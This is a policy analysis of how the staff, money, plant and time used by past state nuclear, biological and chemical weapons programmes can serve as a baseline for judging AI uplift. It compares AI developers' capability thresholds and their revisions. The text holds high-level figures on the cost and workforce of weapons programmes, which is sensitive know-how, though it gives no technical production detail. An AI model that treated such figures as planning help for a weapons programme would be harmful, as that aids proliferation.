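# How much a weapons programme needs: state programmes as a baseline for judging AI uplift

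## What is being compared, and why state programmes are the yardstick

States that set out to acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons have had to build programmes with staff, budgets, sites and schedules, some of them very large. Historians and inspectors have reconstructed many of these programmes, and their figures, though disputed, show roughly what it takes to acquire a weapon. People who judge the risks of artificial intelligence now use the figures as a baseline for asking whether AI lets a proliferator, meaning a state or group trying to acquire such a weapon, manage with less. For example, if a state once needed thousands of people for a weapon, they want to know how many it would need with AI.

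According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to AI models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. A government with laboratories and paid staff is a different case from a novice, and the evidence on governments is thinner. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, examined the whole path from research to delivery. It relied on a survey, interviews and a workshop of specialists because few historical cases or data sets link AI to such weapons. It concluded, based on informed opinion rather than measurement, that AI's effect as of 2025 had been evolutionary, not revolutionary.

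State programmes are the yardstick because nothing else is on the right scale. Researchers can time a person using an AI system on one task over hours or weeks, but a weapons programme involves many tasks over years, with construction, testing and management in between. Every nuclear programme that has produced a weapon belonged to a state.

### What each kind of programme consumes

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, accounts for most of the cost of a nuclear warhead. The United Nations report *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) puts its share at between two-thirds and four-fifths for a series of plutonium warheads, depending on how many are made. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) gives the reasons: the materials and the equipment for making them have few civilian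 uses, governments control both tightly, and a state that makes its own material spends heavily and risks discovery. Warheads are a smaller share of the cost when a state also wants aircraft and missiles. They came to no more than about a ninth of the total in the modest force that the UN report costed.

Biological programmes need far less plant than nuclear ones, and much of the equipment has civilian uses. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the plant for a large biological arsenal might cost under ten million dollars, while the cheapest overt route to one nuclear bomb a year cost about two hundred million. Skilled research staff therefore make up a larger share of what a biological programme needs, but it is less clear how scarce they are. The Office called industrial microbiologists "widely available", and the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons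 and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969) says that many countries had much of the expertise, since a vaccine industry requires similar skills. Both judgements concern production, however. The Office placed the main difficulty later, in making a dependable weapon, and the UN report says that technical problems would grow with the scale and complexity of the system. A state can therefore have plenty of microbiologists and still lack the people its programme depends on.

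Chemical programmes depend on industrial plant, because the effect of a chemical weapon rises roughly in proportion to the quantity used, and an arsenal of military value runs to hundreds of tons. The United Nations experts tied the scale, cost and duration of a chemical programme to the country's existing chemical industry and its supply of trained chemists and engineers. They noted that a state would also have to add research centres, test grounds and storage depots. A country with a large chemical industry has already met much of the cost, while one without it has to build or import the capacity, and saving scientists' time does little to help with that.

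### Five kinds of resource

"Effort" covers several things that AI might affect differently. Labour is total working time, measured in person-years. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, so 100 people working for five years supply 500 person-years. Scarce expertise comes from the few people a programme cannot replace by hiring more staff, often because their skill is learned through practice and from colleagues and cannot be fully written down. Money can buy the other resources, but only if someone will sell them. Facilities and materials include sites, plant, equipment and the supplies the plant consumes. Time is the calendar duration from decision to weapon, and it matters separately from cost because a long programme gives other states longer to find and stop it.

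The United Nations consultants of 1967 warned that money alone gives an unrealistic picture, and thought highly specialised staff might matter even more than finance. They also mix units within a single paragraph, counting engineers and scientists for warhead plants by number of people, missile workers by peak workforce (the largest number at work at one moment), and bomber assembly by man-hours. These are three different quantities, so the figures can't be compared directly.

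A resource baseline is the people, money, facilities and time that a programme starting now would need without the AI system under judgement. A programme of the 1940s had no AI, but it also had no internet, no modern machine tools and no decades of published research, so an analyst who uses its totals as the baseline credits AI with all of those changes. By 1967, the consultants wrote, simple warheads were already becoming cheaper to develop, because the technology was becoming public knowledge and newcomers could avoid the pioneers' dead ends.

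### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an actor can achieve with an AI system and without it. Resource uplift is that difference expressed as a saving in the people, money, facilities or time needed for the same result.

Any estimate of AI uplift depends on what the actor is assumed to have without the AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as the gain over what an adversary could achieve with other public resources, such as a search engine, the open literature or community forums. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study that made the same kind of comparison. Some participants had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, others had only the internet, and all were asked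 to carry out a common but complex procedure. The study used a working laboratory because describing a task is very different from performing it, especially for people without the relevant expertise.

The word "uplift" implies a gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the evidence does not always show an improvement and because different research communities use the word for different questions. An honest comparison has to allow for the possibility that an AI system makes no difference or wastes its user's time.

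Even without AI, a government can hire specialists and commission research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore suggests that states may gain less from AI than other actors in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialists, proprietary data and advanced laboratories. For example, cutting a tenth from a programme of 10,000 person-years would free 1,000 person-years, five times what a group of twenty could supply in a decade.

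An invented case shows why "AI helps" is too vague a finding. A programme employs 400 people for five years, or 2,000 person-years, and has an even chance of producing a working weapon. A hundred of the staff do engineering analysis, and an AI tool halves their work. If the director lets fifty analysts go, the programme needs only 350 people and 1,750 person-years, but it still takes five years and still has an even chance of success.

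Alternatively, the director could keep everyone. The workshops would then get the results they need sooner, and the programme would end after four years, using 1,600 person-years with the same peak workforce of 400. A cautious director might instead keep both the staff and the schedule and use the freed hours to look for errors, raising the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent. This last programme would look no smaller from outside, but across many such programmes the labour per working weapon would fall from 4,000 person-years to about 3,300.

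Halving the analysis did not halve the programme in any of these cases. Evidence for one outcome also would not establish another, because the earlier finish depends on whether the workshops were waiting for the analysts, while the better odds depend on whether errors of analysis made programmes fail.

### How governments estimated requirements before AI

In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, for a report on the effects of nuclear weapons and on how acquiring them would affect a state's economy and security. Twelve consultants from twelve countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France, India and Nigeria, delivered a unanimous report in October 1967. Diplomats in Geneva were then negotiating a non-proliferation treaty, but according to the UN's account, that year's talks adjourned without a finished draft.

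The United Nations consultants focused their economic chapter on what a state gives up when it puts money and skilled people into nuclear weapons. They found that only about seven countries besides the existing nuclear powers could contemplate even a modest force without taking technical resources from civilian work. Their cost estimates assumed that a country already had the necessary science and industry, and they warned that others would pay considerably more.

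U Thant wanted the 1969 report to give governments a scientifically sound and easily understood account of what chemical and biological weapons do, and he hoped it would become a basis for political and legal action. Fourteen experts wrote it in three sessions between January and June. Resources were not its main concern and take up only part of the last chapter.

U Thant's foreword to the volume repeats his earlier warning that almost any country could make these weapons cheaply, quickly and in secret. The United Nations experts accepted that any developing country could get a limited capability, but held that a sophisticated armoury would be very costly and would require a sound industrial base and a body of well-trained scientists. The two positions are compatible because they concern different arsenals, which is a good reason to define "a weapon" before estimating what is needed to make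 one. The report was put to the political use U Thant had in mind when a United Nations text calling for a convention against such weapons invoked its conclusions.

After the Cold War, the Senate committees on Foreign Relations and Governmental Affairs wanted help strengthening American policy against the spread of these weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, responded with two reports. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), published in August, covered the consequences of proliferation and the policy tools against it. The companion paper on technologies, published that December, assessed the "level of effort, commitment, and resources" that a state would need. The office's analysts looked for the steps that take longest or that a state can hardly master without outside help, since controls work best there, and for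 signs by which others might detect a programme.

The UN's experts and Congress's analysts estimated what a state would need for a weapons programme using the technology then available. They did not set out to compare a state that had a particular tool with the same state without it, so an assessment of AI has to add that comparison.

### Evidence of need, or a label for an actor

In an argument about AI, the headcount or budget of a past state programme can serve as evidence of what the work required, but it shows the resources a government chose to use, which may be far more than the minimum needed. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that Iraq spent ten to twenty times the cost of a minimal nuclear programme, because it pursued several enrichment technologies at once, built duplicates of some facilities, kept the work secret and wanted a fairly substantial arsenal.

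When "a programme on Iraq's scale" is used as a label, it means a class of actor: a government with revenue, a bureaucracy, foreign suppliers and police to guard the sites. The headcount is shorthand for all of that. AI developers also describe their capability thresholds by class of actor. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's phrase "non-subject matter expert".

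Arguments go wrong when they switch from one use to the other. Suppose AI did let 500 people do the technical work of 1,000. That would not mean that any organisation with 500 employees was comparable to the states that once employed 1,000, because AI would not have given it revenue, suppliers or protection from the police.

### The steps of the assessment

Judging AI uplift from the headcount of a past state programme takes seven steps, and their order matters because an early mistake carries through to the end.

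1. Fix the question: which actor, which weapon, and what the actor would have without the AI system.
2. Collect the historical figures for people, money, plant and time, together with the disputes about them.
3. Make the figures comparable, since a peak workforce, a lifetime total and a budget in old dollars do not belong in one column.
4. Find what limited past programmes. More labour does nothing for a programme that is short of material.
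5. Measure what AI changes, task by task, against similar people without it.
6. Work out the effect on the whole programme, which depends on how much of the work those tasks make up and on which other tasks have to wait for them.
7. Say what follows for proliferation. A cheaper programme is still one that somebody has to want, and Bajema and Zarka treat intent as a decisive factor that greater capability does not supply.

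## Choosing the actor, the weapon and the comparison

To make the question precise, one has to state who gets the help, what weapon they want, what other help they would have had and how large a change counts. AI developers have to settle the same points when they write capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a threshold for state weapons programmes in March 2025 and had replaced the wording twice by the end of May 2026. It has also published verdicts on particular models, so readers can check how far a verdict depends on the wording.

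### A threshold for novices

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

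The actor is fairly clear here, but the current wording gives no comparison. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more exact. Anthropic planned to compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic admits in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

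The 2025 document also contains two different versions of the novice threshold. In the main table Anthropic wrote of helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, but in the detailed appendix it wrote "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helped only with production would meet the appendix version but arguably not the table version. Anyone estimating the effect on a whole programme needs to know which one Anthropic meant, because help with one stage can leave the others as hard as before.

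Neither version puts a number on "significantly". For a trial in which people drafted plans with or without Claude, Anthropic chose a cut-off of 2.8 times the comparison group's score (*Risk Report*, February 2026). The comparison group scored 25 per cent, so people using Claude would have had to score 70 per cent. If the comparison group had scored 40 per cent, even a perfect score with Claude would have been only 2.5 times as high, below the cut-off. The size of change that counts as significant therefore has to be chosen together with the comparison.

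Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, which was below the cut-off. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway because, given all the evidence, it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

### From state programmes to scarce specialists

Anthropic's March 2025 policy introduced a separate threshold, CBRN-4, for actors who already had experts. A model would reach it if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Under the policy's working definition, the model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed biological weapons team.

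The working definition is much narrower than the threshold it is meant to explain. CBRN-4 covers nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons as well as biological ones, but the definition mentions only biologists. CBRN-4 also concerns state programmes with relevant experts, while the definition starts from people with entry-level skills. An AI system that saved a nuclear programme three years of work would fit the phrase "substantially accelerating existing processes" but fall outside the definition.

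Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its threshold, as Anthropic quoted it that month, covered systems able to "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons. It no longer mentioned states, so a private group with experts would count too. A new condition required potential damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", which probably limited the threshold to biological weapons in practice. Anthropic thought chemical weapons were less likely to cause harm on a catastrophic scale, since an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks and might be detected along the way.

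Nuclear weapons had dropped out as well. The only threshold in the current policy that could cover work on them is for AI that fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where such acceleration could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only research on AI itself. Its verdicts on CB-1 and CB-2 therefore don't cover a state that wants a nuclear weapon.

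Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, changed the CB-2 threshold again, and version 3.4 kept the new wording. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons with potential for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to take the work from design to deployment when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

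Footnotes make several of the terms more specific. The team might have "millions of dollars" and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. The small number of specialists could be in the hundreds, and "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The harm is comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

These details make the May 2026 threshold easier to test than the earlier ones. But it concerns only scarce expertise, one of the five resources a programme uses. AI could save a team a great deal of labour, money and time without replacing a world-leading specialist.

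### Clarification or higher bar

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests of the model, came out two days after the May revision. It prints the old and new wordings side by side and describes the change as a clarification of what Anthropic had always intended. Anthropic also believed that its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the threshold would still work under the new wording. Anthropic (2026) used a stronger word on its page of policy updates, where it said that the new version "revises" the threshold to track the threat more closely.

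Anthropic's point about its earlier arguments doesn't settle whether it raised the threshold. If every reason to think a model falls short of the old threshold is also a reason to think it falls short of the new one, then the new one is at least as hard to reach. That would be true whether Anthropic had clarified the old threshold or raised it.

The bar did rise in most respects. Any significant help counted under the February wording, including better planning, faster analysis or fewer mistakes, whereas the May wording counts help only if it removes the need for a rare specialist. The new wording also assumes that a team needs such a specialist and that a lack of them is the main thing holding programmes back. A well-funded state might manage with a larger group of competent scientists, and an AI system could then help it a great deal without replacing a world-class specialist.

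Several ordinary obstacles can also together stop a programme that none of them would have stopped alone. As an invented example, suppose a team must get past five independent obstacles and has a 50 per cent chance at each. It succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 per cent, the team succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, more than five times as often, although the model has replaced nobody. This would have counted as help under the February wording but might not under the May wording.

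The May wording is also looser in one respect. The February threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the May footnote requires only consequences comparable to it or worse. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would meet the new severity condition but not the old one. The new threshold is therefore not strictly harder to cross, though the change probably removes more cases than it adds.

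There are good reasons to narrow the threshold, although this changes its meaning rather than clarifying it. Almost any capable assistant saves experts some time, so "significantly help" could cover models that don't let anyone do anything they couldn't do before. Under a broad threshold, safeguards against every possible use could also get in the way of ordinary biology. In February, Anthropic was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would be worth the loss to beneficial research.

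The choice matters for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that it fell short of CB-2 because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Those weaknesses are good evidence that the model could not replace a leading specialist, but weaker evidence that it could not help an expert team, which could supply the judgement itself and use the model to work faster.

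### The June and September verdicts

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That description comes close to meeting the February wording on the actor and the size of the change, because that wording covered significant help to actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold, because Anthropic did not tie the uplift to a weapon more destructive than COVID-19. But the argument under the February wording would have been mostly about severity, whereas under the May wording the answer can be no for as long as the model cannot do a leading specialist's job.

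Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 in May had already left a similar gap. Anthropic judged that the model gave limited help to actors who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up the work of those who already had the expertise. Speeding up existing work was one of the three examples in the March 2025 threshold. The uncertainty applies most obviously to a state programme with its own scientists.

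In September 2026 Anthropic again found that a model, this time Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities but did not cross CB-2, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty". It released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described rare expert talent as "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons", a claim that can be tested against the record of past programmes. If poor management or a failure to get from the laboratory to production stopped those programmes, a model could change a programme's prospects while staying below CB-2.

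Better tests would not have removed all of this difficulty. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as an example. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, therefore has to interpret ambiguous wording using inconclusive evidence.

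The outcome also matters less for safeguards than it once would have. If a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as the current ones to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. It also recommends that every developer secure its models against even attackers with ample staff and resources, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

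### What "moderately resourced" means

None of Anthropic's documents gives a staff size for a "moderately resourced" programme. In 2025 the company defined the threshold by skill, with entry-level PhD biologists at one end and a world-class state team at the other, but didn't give the size of either team. The size of the starting team matters a great deal, because ten biologists who reach the standard of a world-class team may still be too few to do its work, while a thousand might be enough.

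The adjectives don't form a scale either. In one *Risk Report*, Anthropic described the people it was worried about as "moderately resourced threat actors", "already well-resourced actors" and "already-sufficiently-resourced threat actors". Three months later, it changed the threshold from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" teams. Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification, though a reader might take it as a move to richer actors.

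The closest any of these thresholds comes to a budget is "millions of dollars", which is given only as an example. Converting that into labour requires a cost per person-year. If salary, laboratory space and supplies came to $250,000 per person-year, an invented figure, $2 million would pay for four people for two years and $20 million would pay for forty, and "millions" could describe either sum.

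The figure of "hundreds" in the other footnote is a guess at how many people in the world have the rare expertise, not how many work for the programme.

When someone claims that AI has brought a weapon within reach of "a moderately resourced state", the first questions are how many staff, how much money and how much time that state is assumed to have. Whether those resources are enough also depends on the weapon. By the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 estimates, a few million dollars would have covered much of the cost of a biological plant but very little of the cost of a nuclear one.

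### Compared with which alternative

Anthropic's comparison with 2023 has the advantage of being fixed. The company chose this comparison to see how much risk the current generation of models creates. If the baseline moved forward every year, each model might add only a little to the one before, and a large total change could build up without any single model appearing responsible.

Like a baseline from the 1940s, though, a fixed date counts other people's progress, here that of rival developers, as uplift from the model under test. That is fine for judging AI as a whole, but not for deciding whether to withhold one model, because a proliferator who can't get that model may be able to use another that is nearly as good. The February report allows for this by assessing both the risk that Anthropic's models add to that from other developers' models and the risk if the whole industry had models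 and practices like Anthropic's.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.8 also relied on a comparison with another of its models, Mythos Preview. Because Opus 4.8 did not outperform Mythos Preview on the tests that mattered most for CB-2, the company used automated tests and ran no new trials with people. The comparison is reasonable evidence about capability, provided that the verdict on Mythos Preview was sound, but it is weaker evidence about risk. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable model open to general users, so more people could use it than Mythos Preview, and a less capable model can still help more people.

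A state programme's alternatives to the model include hiring people as well as using other software. The May wording allows for this better than the earlier ones because it compares the model with recruiting a specialist. But it considers only one top-ranked recruit, and a real programme might choose three good scientists instead.

### How other frameworks put the question

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a "High" threshold for helping novices and a "Critical" threshold that covered helping experts create novel threats. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described actors by their resources. Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025 to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The code's safety chapter describes a category of risk but doesn't set a capability threshold.

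| Framework | Actor | Resources | Weapon | Comparison | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-4, March 2025 | State programmes with expert teams | "Moderately resourced" | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | None stated | "Substantially uplift" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as expert-backed teams | "Moderately resourced" | Chemical or biological, far worse than COVID-19 | None in the threshold | "Significantly help" |
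| Anthropic, CB-1, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | Known chemical or biological | None stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2, July 2026 | Team with support from recent PhDs | Millions of dollars, as an example | Novel chemical or biological, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023, as an example | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
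| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background | None stated | Known biological or chemical | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful assistance |
| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | Experts | None stated | Novel and highly dangerous biological or chemical | None stated | Enables development |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors in set scenarios | Low to medium | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Set scenarios | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
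| EU Code, July 2025 | Malicious actors | None stated | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | None in the description | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact |

No row gives a headcount, and only CB-2 mentions a sum of money. The dates in the comparison column also differ, with OpenAI comparing its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the AI models of 2023. The two companies could therefore run the same test on the same model and report different amounts of uplift. If two developers both say that their models have crossed their "biological threshold", or both say that they have not, the models may still differ in what they can do.

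The thresholds that mention novices also help little in judging states, which can usually hire people with science degrees. CBRN-4 and CB-2 are closer to a state's situation, CBRN-4 more so because it named state programmes and counted acceleration.

### A threshold as a measurable question

The figures in this example are invented. A team of ten people with recent doctorates has five million dollars and two years to complete a harmless project that independent specialists accept as equal in difficulty to the weapons project. The team succeeds if it finishes the whole project in that time.

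Such teams succeed 20 per cent of the time with the tools of 2023, and 60 per cent if a world-leading specialist joins them. Without the specialist, they succeed 50 per cent of the time with the AI system under test and 45 per cent with the other AI tools now on the market. The successful teams need 24 months with the tools of 2023 and 16 months with the system under test.

Each wording then needs a rule for how much is enough. Leaving severity aside, the same results give these verdicts:

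| Question | Rule chosen for the example | Result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system substantially accelerate the work? (March 2025) | Time falls by at least a quarter | Falls by a third | Yes |
| Does it significantly help the team? (February 2026) | Chance of success at least doubles | 2.5 times as high | Yes |
| Does it substitute for a leading specialist? (May 2026) | It supplies at least 80 per cent of the specialist's gain | 30 of 40 points, or 75 per cent | No |
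| Does it help more than other current AI? | Chance of success at least doubles | 1.1 times as high | No |

Each verdict could change under a different rule. If the developer had set the May threshold at 70 per cent of the specialist's gain instead of 80, the model would have crossed it. The developer therefore has to fix the rule before the results come in, so that it can't pick one that gives the verdict it wants.

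The four questions in the example hold the team and its budget fixed, whereas an estimate of resource uplift would hold the chance of success fixed. If ten people with the AI system did as well as sixteen without it over the same two years, the system would have saved twelve person-years. That saving could be compared with the labour used in a past programme, which isn't possible with a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed".

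Such a study would cost 200 million dollars with ten teams in each of its four conditions. At that size, success rates of 50 and 60 per cent differ by only one team. Developers instead test people and models on shorter substitute tasks.

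## What nuclear weapons programmes took in people, money and plant

The developers' thresholds contain no headcounts, so figures for a whole weapons programme have to come from history. The best-documented nuclear weapons programme is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. South Africa later built six weapons for a small fraction of the cost, while Iraq spent billions of dollars before the 1991 Gulf War without completing a weapon. The American figures come mostly from the project's own accounts, but those for South Africa and Iraq depend much more on later statements by officials and foreign inspectors.

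### The Manhattan Project's workforce

The Manhattan Project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. The historian Alex Wellerstein took this number from a once-secret personnel report from just after the war (*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, 2013). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives about 130,000, which may be the same figure rounded up.

Peak employment figures leave out everyone who had already left. By December 1946 the contractors had hired about 610,000 people, a total Wellerstein read off a graph, and more than 560,000 of them had gone. Many left when construction finished, but many others resigned or lost their jobs while the work was still going on. On the building sites at Hanford, in Washington State, turnover averaged 20 per cent a month, and three people resigned for every one dismissed.

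Some of the 610,000 arrived after the war. Wellerstein estimated that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. No record gives this number directly, so he assumed that the project replaced about 17 per cent of its workers every month, the rate that best reproduced the recorded hires, and subtracted the later arrivals. He told a reader who questioned the constant rate that the real one had varied a lot, reaching about 42 per cent among Oak Ridge construction workers in November 1945. He also notes that someone hired twice may be counted twice. Half a million is still a reasonable round figure, and the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar one, more than 500,000 people over five years.

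If 17 per cent of the workers left each month, the average job lasted about six months, so half a million people supplied far fewer than half a million person-years. Wellerstein mentions estimates of about 600,000 people in total for the first Soviet bomb, but he doesn't give their source, and the total is a poor measure of how much work people did unless one also knows how long they stayed.

The length of the Manhattan Project depends on where one starts counting. The US government funded research from 1940, but the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* argues that counting from the earliest fission research hides a change of direction in late 1942. Until then the bomb had existed mostly on paper, and the first test followed in July 1945, less than three years later. The work took place at several hundred sites. The three major ones were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford, and the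 weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

### Where the money went

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a summary from the study behind Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit* (1998), breaks the sum down by site. The summary relies on *The New World*, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) adds that history's split of costs between "plant" and "operations".

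| Item | Cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Share of total | Part of the item spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plants, Oak Ridge | 1,005 | 53% | 77% |
| Plutonium works, Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Headquarters and utilities, Oak Ridge | 156 | 8% | 65% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
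| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Laboratories, Oak Ridge | 27 | 1% | 44% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

The plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs account for 74 per cent of the total. The share rises to 82 per cent with the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge, which agrees with Wellerstein's "some 80%". Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, accounts for 4 per cent. Wellerstein puts its staff at a couple of thousand at most, or under 2 per cent of the peak workforce.

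The totals are more reliable than some of the detail. According to Brookings, the cost of each facility in each year is apparently unknown. Hewlett and Anderson didn't define "plant" and "operations". Wellerstein's best guess is that plant means construction and large single purchases, while operations means daily running costs, but that would make it odd that 91 per cent of the research and development money appears under plant. The accounts also leave out what the Army Air Forces spent on converting bombers and training their crews, but Brookings puts that at $76 million in 1996 prices, less than half of one per cent of the project's cost.

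The historian Stan Norris posted monthly spending figures from the same official history under Wellerstein's article on the workforce. They show that the government had spent about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, more than half of it in 1944. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. The familiar total of "two billion dollars" is a fair rounding, although spending continued after the war and reached $2.19 billion by the end of 1946.

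### What the laboratory's small share means for AI

An AI research assistant would help most directly at a place like Los Alamos. If it had halved the laboratory's costs, the project would have saved $37 million, or 2 per cent of its total cost. Halving every item that the accounts label as laboratories or research would have saved about $85 million, or 4.5 per cent. Even if all that research had been free, the project would have saved only about 9 per cent. Anyone who claims that AI could cut the cost of a programme like this by a fifth therefore has to explain how it would make the plants cheaper to build or run.

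That is possible, because the plants needed a lot of engineering. The accounts group the engineers who designed the buildings and equipment with the crews who put them up, so the largest items include some work that AI might help with. The table doesn't show how much. Estimating AI's effect would require a breakdown by type of work, but the official history divides the money by place.

Cost is also a poor guide to how much a programme depends on something. Los Alamos was cheap compared with Oak Ridge, but without it there would have been fissile material and no bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no atomic bomb without scientists, but added that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". A proliferator with plenty of material and no competent designers might gain a lot from help that cost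 very little.

The wartime German project had the opposite shortage. Wellerstein argues that the Germans' scientific understanding was not very far behind, despite several mistakes, but that they never came close to turning it into industrial production. He thinks this mattered much more than whether their leading physicist fully understood chain reactions. If he is right, a better research assistant would have helped them little.

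### South Africa

South Africa began building a pilot enrichment plant in 1971, dismantled its weapons in 1990 and 1991, and disclosed them in 1993. The most detailed official account is by Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling. He puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The programme completed six of the seven weapons planned.

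Stumpf doesn't say what the sum covers, and it may leave out most of the cost of the enrichment plant. The plant was in full operation by March 1977, so if the ten years ran from the late 1970s to the end of the programme in 1989, they began after the government had paid for most of it. Spending of this kind dominated the American accounts. The plant also made fuel for a research reactor and test fuel for a power station, so any estimate of the weapons programme's total cost has to divide the plant's cost between civilian and military use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, spent 21 months comparing the plant's operating records with its declared output. That comparison is good evidence about the material and the weapons, but not about the spending.

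The best staff figures come from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that interviewed South African officials. The man widely believed to have led the early design research in the 1970s said it occupied only three engineers. In the early 1980s the state arms company Armscor had about 100 employees at its weapons site. About 40 of them worked directly on weapons, and only 20 built the devices. By 1989 the workforce had grown to 300, with about half directly involved in weapons work and the rest mostly in administration and security.

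These numbers cover only the staff at the weapons site, not the people who built and ran the enrichment plant. Saying that South Africa made the bomb with 300 people is therefore the same mistake as saying that the United States made it with the couple of thousand at Los Alamos. Neither ISIS nor Stumpf gives a figure for the enrichment staff.

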